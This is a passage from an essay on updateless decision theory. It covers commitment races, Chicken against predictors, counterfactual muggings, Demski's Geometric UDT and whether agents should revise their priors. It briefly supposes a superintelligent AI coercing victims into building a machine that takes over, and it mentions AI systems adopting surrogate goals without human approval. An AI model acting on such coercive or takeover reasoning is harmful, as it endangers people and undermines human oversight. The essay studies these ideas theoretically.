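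Recent work tries to make safe Pareto improvements more practical. Sauerberg and Oesterheld, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), study improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They proved that determining whether such an improvement exists is computationally hard in some cases, and found efficient methods for others. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers might accidentally rule them out. For example, a rule that an AI system may never change its goals without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to approve the change. Participants in a February 2026 workshop stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests that look for unambiguously bad behaviour in AI models (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Summer Update 2026*).

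### Would updateless agents survive?

Agents that often crash might disappear, and commitment races would then matter less. Soto's comparison with gamblers suggests that this could happen to updateless agents. A gambler who stakes everything on each of ten even-money bets, with a 60 percent chance of winning each one, has a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left. An agent that commits to aggression because it expects others to yield similarly stakes a great deal on one estimate, whereas an updateful agent can see what its opponent has done and avoid the crash.

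Soto doesn't know whether this advantage would outweigh what updateful agents lose by being exploited when people train AI systems, when such systems compete on Earth, or when they meet across galaxies.

The Chicken table gives a partial answer. Suppose many agents meet in random pairs, and those with higher payoffs become more common. While fewer than one in nineteen have committed to daring, the committed agents do better than the flexible ones and multiply. Above that share, they crash into each other so often that the flexible agents do better. Selection therefore leads to a mixture in which about 5 percent of agents are committed. If agents lost only 2 units in a crash, a third would be committed.

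An updateless agent doesn't have to commit to daring, since its prior might favour staying flexible. But selection can make its prior out of date. Suppose an agent froze its prior when only 1 percent of the others had committed, and so committed to daring. If other agents copy its successful strategy until 10 percent have committed, it averages −1, while a flexible agent averages −0.55. The committed agent might have planned for this change, but only if its prior allowed for it and its policy let it respond.

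DiGiovanni doubts that selection favours updatelessness as such. In this view, selection favours agents that others treat better after observing them, and an updateful agent can get the same benefit by binding itself when it expects to need to. DiGiovanni argues that paying in a one-off counterfactual mugging would be a disadvantage. This argument works if a single coin toss, or a single digit of pi, decides the matter for every agent and goes against those who pay. If each agent faced its own toss, those who paid would average $450 and those who refused would get nothing, so selection would favour paying. DiGiovanni also cites research in which some forms of trial-and-error learning lead agents to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which suggests that training won't necessarily produce updateless agents.

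How well aggression works also depends on the other agents. Kokotajlo points out that bullying is attractive only if most potential victims give in, and that evolution and culture have given people many defences against it, such as anger and a desire for revenge. AI systems that learn from people might acquire similar defences. Many people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Kokotajlo thinks that societies of AI systems will probably develop norms against such coercion and enforce them better than people do, but he still considers the risk unacceptably high.

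Dai is less hopeful. People often give in to threats, even empty ones, so a machine that learns from them may do the same. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent them from rebelling, which limits what they can take. But a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build a machine that shares the exploiter's goals and then let that machine take over. Kokotajlo's kidnapping example depends on a government stronger than the kidnappers, and agents that commit before they have met anyone don't yet have such a government.

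## Can an agent keep the strategic gains and still revise its prior?

An agent would have no reason to commit early if it could keep learning without becoming easier to threaten. The obvious way to build such an agent is to let it learn everything first and then decide which information to use. For example, Alice may know that the predictor has dared, but she doesn't have to act on it.

Soto argued in 2024 that this only moves the problem up a level, because the agent still needs a procedure for deciding which information to use. If Alice's procedure uses everything she knows, she swerves once the predictor has dared, and the predictor dares because it foresees this. If her procedure instead ignores the predictor's move, an ordinary predictor swerves. But Alice is then acting from a fixed prior again, because she chose the procedure before she knew anything about the predictor she faces,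 and she will crash if it is one that always dares.

She could let some other fact decide, such as the light by the road, but only if ordinary predictors can't control it. If she uses everything she knows during the game to judge whether they can, a predictor may be able to influence her judgement. If she judges this beforehand, she is relying on her prior.

One commenter objected to describing the problem as a tradeoff between updating and not updating. Like Yudkowsky, the commenter saw no need for the agent to stay ignorant. On this view, the agent only delays using what it knows, so that others can follow the reasoning behind its policy. But the agent still has to choose that policy without using what it has learned.

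### When the agent knows what is coming

The regress causes the least trouble for an agent that knows which situations it will meet. Suppose Omega may offer a mugging based on the trillionth digit of pi. If the only other use for the digit is to answer a question on a quiz show, the agent can plan to calculate it when the host asks, give the answer and then forget it. If the mugging is the only situation in which ignorance helps, the agent can plan to pay Omega and use the digit everywhere else. Either plan keeps both the strategic gain and the value of the information. Soto gives this example but thinks agents rarely have such foresight, because they usually don't know which situations they will face, how a piece of information would help, or even what there is to learn.

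*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) contains a result that requires less foresight. The agent needs to know only which facts a predictor will hold fixed when it works out what the agent would have done. The example uses two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75 percent of the time. If the second bit is 0, Omega asks for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent that would have paid the $1. The agent may look at the first bit before it decides.

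Always paying: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

Paying only if the first bit is 1: 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

Looking is therefore worth 12.5 cents, as long as Omega keeps the first bit fixed when it imagines the second bit differently. If Omega instead imagines both bits as 0, the selective agent never receives the $2 and loses an average of 12.5 cents. The agent would then do better to choose a policy before looking.

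In general, let x stand for the facts that the predictor holds fixed and π for a policy covering everything else. Then

Σ P(x) · max over π of E[U | π, x] ≥ max over π of Σ P(x) · E[U | π, x]

This is Good's theorem with policies in place of actions. The agent should update on every fact of this kind before choosing a policy, which agrees with Demski and colleagues' advice about the demonstration flips. The result doesn't cover facts that the policy influences, such as the predictor's move in Chicken.

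With mathematical facts, it may also be unclear what the predictor holds fixed. Suppose a digit is really 1, and Omega pays an agent that would have handed over money if the digit had been 0. Two agents can calculate the digit, and each has decided to pay only if Omega's request contradicts its calculation. In that case, the agent must be inside Omega's imagined world, where it loses no real money by paying. Omega imagines that world by altering the calculations it can recognize. One agent calculates in an obvious way, so its imagined version gets 0 and refuses. The other uses a disguised method that Omega overlooks, so its imagined version gets 1 and pays. Omega rewards only the second agent, although both follow the same policy. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this kind of problem unfair because Omega rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does.

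*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* suggests a more conventional approach, in which the agent uses everything it currently knows to bind itself to policies for problems it expects. Such an agent should handle Newcomb's problem if it anticipated the problem, and it would differ from an updateless agent mainly in how it treats commitments from around the time of its creation. The essay suggests preventing foolish commitments at that stage with a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is intelligent, but it leaves open whether anyone can construct such a prior.

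### Partly updateless agents

Soto sees an infinite array of partly updateless agents between the agent that never revises its prior and the one that always does. These agents update on some kinds of information and not on others, so they can't all be ranked by how updateless they are. For example, an agent that updates only on its calculations pays Omega when the bet is on a coin and refuses when it is on a digit of pi, while an agent that updates only on its observations does the reverse.

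*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a method in which an early state of belief chooses the policy that a better-informed agent carries out. Soto thinks real agents most resemble a version of this method in which the part that chooses the policy also keeps learning, but much more slowly than the part that acts. If the slower part favours paying Omega, the agent will pay for a long time, until that part has learned enough to change the policy. Like Demski's "eventual learning", this gives up some dynamic consistency. Soto believes that any problem this method can't solve is unsolvable in principle.

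None of this settles which information an agent should update on. In Chicken, Alice should let her driving depend on the predictor's move only if she assigns the always-daring type a probability above 10 percent, so a rule that required the same choice of every Alice would be wrong given some Alices' priors.

Deciding how much thinking to take into account is just as hard. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski considers a mugging in which Omega bets on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many primality tests should count. Suppose the number has 20 digits, and Omega asks for $100 if it is composite and pays $1,000 if it is prime.

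| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its length | 2.2% | −$76 |
| Also that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it | 8.3% | −$9 |
| Also that 7 doesn't divide it | 9.7% | $6 |
| A complete test, which shows it is composite | 0% | −$100 |

The agent pays if it stops after dividing by 7, but not if it stops one step earlier or finishes the test. Nothing about the numbers makes that step the right place to stop.

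A reader suggested that the agent judge the bet by Omega's uncertainty at the time Omega chose it, instead of by its own. Demski replied that this would commit the agent to some very bad deals. For example, it might give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world it had always considered incredibly unlikely, just because Omega had thought that world likely. The reader dropped the suggestion but pointed out that how Omega chooses its bets still matters. If Omega deliberately searches for complicated false statements to bet on, an agent should refuse to pay even if it can't tell that a given statement is false.

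### Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent that can't tell which information to ignore might still limit what it sacrifices for possibilities that turn out to be false. One proposal, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor, is to treat the branches or hypotheses in a prior as parties to a negotiation. The agent looks for a policy that all of them could accept, instead of adding up their utilities with fixed weights.

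In a toy case from Demski's 2024 essay, Omega tosses one coin and visits an agent five times. On each visit, Omega asks for $100 if the coin landed heads or pays $10,000 if it landed tails. The agent starts with $500 and chooses how often to pay by maximizing the product of its final wealth in the two branches. This is the Nash bargaining solution if failure to agree would leave both branches with nothing.

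| Visits at which it pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and averages $10,400. An agent that maximizes expected money under even odds pays all five times and averages $25,250. No odds would make paying exactly twice its only best choice, though it would be indifferent between all six options if it gave heads a probability of 100/101, about 99 percent. In this sense, the bargain treats a fair coin as if it were heavily biased towards heads.

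The case is less impressive than it looks because an ordinary updateless agent with even odds would also pay twice if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. The diminishing value of money could therefore explain the same restraint. The result also requires a fallback of $0. If the branches instead fell back on refusing to pay, each would keep $500, and the heads branch could only lose by agreeing to pay. Demski acknowledges that a branch facing a mugging has no reason to bargain over that mugging alone, but suggests it might agree to pay as part of a larger deal.

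### Geometric UDT

In November 2025, Demski made a definite proposal in *Geometric UDT*, named after the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, taking the root doesn't change which option is best, so maximizing the product is enough.

The agent divides its prior into hypotheses H. It then works out the fallback policy π₀, which is whatever an updateful agent would do, and chooses the policy π that maximizes

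Π (E[U | π, H] − E[U | π₀, H]), multiplied over all hypotheses H

Each factor is the amount that one hypothesis gains over the fallback, which is what the updateful agent would have achieved under that hypothesis. Demski also offers a version that gives more probable hypotheses more weight. Even without those weights, a hypothesis has more influence on the fallback as the evidence for it grows, because the updateful agent acts on that evidence. Bargaining can only improve on the fallback under each hypothesis.

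The proposal stops the machine in the puppies and rainbows example from ignoring what it learns. In the troublesome version, where humans care equally about both worlds, the fallback is to make whatever humans in each world value. Always making rainbows has a higher expected utility, but the bargain rules it out because rainbows would be worth nothing if humans value puppies. Any extra rainbows mean fewer puppies, so the machine keeps to the fallback.

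Other cases leave room for trade. Suppose half of each world is dry and half is wet. Puppies are worth 70 in a dry half and 20 in a wet half, and rainbows are worth 20 in a dry half and 80 in a wet half. By putting puppies in both dry halves and rainbows in both wet halves, the machine achieves 140 if humans value puppies and 160 if they value rainbows. The fallback would achieve only 90 and 100.

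Complete class theorems guarantee that the chosen policy maximizes expected utility under some prior if no other policy could do better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. Demski calls this prior "fair" and the prior that describes what the agent believes "honest". In the original puppies problem, the honest prior gives each hypothesis 50 percent, while the fair prior gives puppies 10/19, or about 53 percent. At those odds, making only rainbows is no better than making what humans value. The agent adopts the fair prior before it observes anything and never revises it, so it remains updateless. The agent also can't bargain on behalf of a possibility its honest prior left out.

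Demski says the proposal solves the problems raised in the 2024 essay. It does work against some imaginary beings. For example, a woman who thinks somebody in another world might reward her for never carrying an umbrella will still carry one under dark clouds, because leaving it at home would make her worse off in the ordinary world than the fallback would.

The lizard case is harder. The lizards reward agents that behave updatefully on Earth, and the fallback is updateful. Under the Lizard World hypothesis, the agent therefore gets the reward if it refuses Omega and loses it if it pays. The agent must refuse, however small the reward or improbable Lizard World. Under ordinary updateless decision theory with even odds, it would have paid when the reward was below $450.

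Something similar happens in Chicken if Alice treats the two kinds of predictor as separate hypotheses. Her fallback is to swerve when the predictor dares, which gets −1 against either kind. Daring regardless would gain her 1 unit against the ordinary predictor and lose her 9 against the always-daring one. So she swerves even if she thinks only one predictor in a thousand always dares. If she treats "one of these two kinds" as a single hypothesis, with 5 percent for the always-daring kind, daring regardless has an expected payoff of −0.5 and the fallback −1, so she dares.

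In the mugging, likewise, the agent pays if "Omega with a fair coin" is a single hypothesis and refuses if heads and tails are separate hypotheses. Demski meant the weighting by probability to reduce this sensitivity to how the prior is divided, but it can't turn a loss into a gain. Without a rule for dividing the prior, the proposal doesn't determine which strategic gains the agent keeps.

Demski points out a further failure when two hypotheses about values are exact opposites. Any policy that produces a gain under one produces a loss under the other, so the only way to avoid a loss is to leave both gains at zero, which makes the whole product zero. The agent would then be indifferent between the fallback and a policy that produces an enormous gain under a third hypothesis without a loss under any other. Puppies and rainbows are already such a pair in the version where humans care about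 both worlds.

If every hypothesis has an opposite, any change that is better under one hypothesis is worse under its opposite. Demski expects such opposites to be common with machine learning techniques, and suggests requiring a good outcome only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that is very likely to include human values. Somebody would have to choose the coalition without knowing what those values are.

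A reader found a flaw that is easier to repair. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so the formula can favour a policy that is worse than the fallback under both hypotheses. For example, if humans care only about their own world, making the opposite of what they value loses 90 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other. The product is 9,000, while the fallback scores zero. The agent can avoid this by considering only policies at least as good as the fallback under every hypothesis.

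### Learning the correct prior

Demski believes that uncertainty about values is a special case of uncertainty about which prior is correct. The imaginary critic in the 2024 essay would give a superintelligent machine exactly the prior that humans have, because a machine with a broader prior would make sacrifices for worlds that humans don't believe in, and one with a better-informed prior might refuse bargains that humans would want it to accept. But nobody can write down the human prior, so the machine would have to estimate it, and the critic agrees that the machine should keep improving its estimate. Demski answers that people are also still working out which prior they endorse, so they shouldn't freeze one either.

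The orthodox reply is that an agent must trust its own prior, because that is the most accurate description of the world it can give. The critic cites the philosopher Ben Levinstein's work on agents that rate possible beliefs by how well they would serve their later decisions. Such an agent tends to rate its own beliefs highest. If the woman with the umbrella thinks the chance of rain is 30 percent, she can't expect to make better decisions by pretending it is 20 percent.

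Demski objects that this holds only for alternative beliefs the agent can spell out. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. If she trusts him completely about X, her probabilities satisfy

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y

so she would adopt whatever number he gave. The critic replies that she needs no new theory for this. She can treat Bob's beliefs as an observation and include a response to them in her policy.

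That may be impossible if Bob's beliefs are as complex as hers. Even if he answered only ten questions, each with one of 100 percentages, she would have to plan for 10²⁰ possible sets of answers. The critic suggests that updating is then just a less computationally demanding substitute for a complete policy. Demski accepts this as one view, but worries that it leaves updateless decision theory as the ideal that agents should approximate.

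Demski's position needs to explain what makes a prior "correct". Accuracy alone isn't enough, because the most accurate prior for a coin that landed heads would have been certain of heads, and an agent with that prior would refuse Omega. Demski calls a coin fair if its toss belongs naturally to a series that comes up heads about half the time and shows no pattern Demski could exploit. Dai also doubts that priors are purely subjective, but regards finding the right one as a task for philosophy and isn't convinced that it has much to do with learning.

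Soto thinks that even this kind of learning is unsafe. Which prior an agent endorses is a fact about the world, and others can respond to it. Suppose Alice starts with a 5 percent probability of meeting an always-daring predictor, but reflection on how to set priors would persuade her that 30 percent is right. An ordinary predictor that foresees this will dare, because Alice will have adopted the 30 percent figure by the time she chooses and will swerve. She loses the strategic gain whether she calls the change "updating" or "finding the correct prior".

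Demski is willing to assume that nobody exploits this kind of revision, as long as the resulting theory also behaves fairly sensibly when somebody does. Under open-minded updatelessness, an agent revises its prior when it discovers a new possibility. A commenter defended this approach by arguing that the agent's policy can include an exception for cases where it knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would be harmful. Without such a reason, the commenter argued, it seems arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness will do more harm than good.

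Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent might want to stop being open-minded only if at least one of three things is true: open-mindedness takes more computation, it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or others treat open-minded agents differently. The third applies in Chicken, because the ordinary predictor dares only if Alice would change her mind.

Demski and Soto also disagreed about whether an agent could reduce the tradeoff by mixing the two approaches. Demski suggested paying Omega a limited number of times, or on some fraction of its visits, to get part of the strategic gain without sacrificing too much in any one branch. Soto replied that being updateless in some problems and updateful in others doesn't reduce the conflict within any single problem. Demski saw no contradiction between the two views, and added that an agent can also compromise within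 a single problem by choosing at random whether to pay.

The five visits support both of them. Paying twice leaves the agent with some money on heads and still brings $20,500 on tails, so mixing is useful to an agent that wants to avoid extremes. But mixing doesn't improve the terms of the exchange, because on every visit, keeping $100 on heads costs the agent $10,000 on tails.

Soto concludes that researchers should stop looking for a solution that works for every prior and study the priors and environments that people and machines actually have. They might find, for example, that some kinds of discovery are usually safe to act on. Demski wants general guidance on designing AI systems, and expects the main results to survive as the simplifying assumptions become more realistic, much as Newton's theory of gravity agrees with general relativity in most practical cases. But Newton's theory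 works well where people most often use it, whereas the assumption that nobody exploits an agent's revisions is least reliable when the agent faces a capable predictor with opposing interests, which is also when a commitment not to revise can be most valuable.
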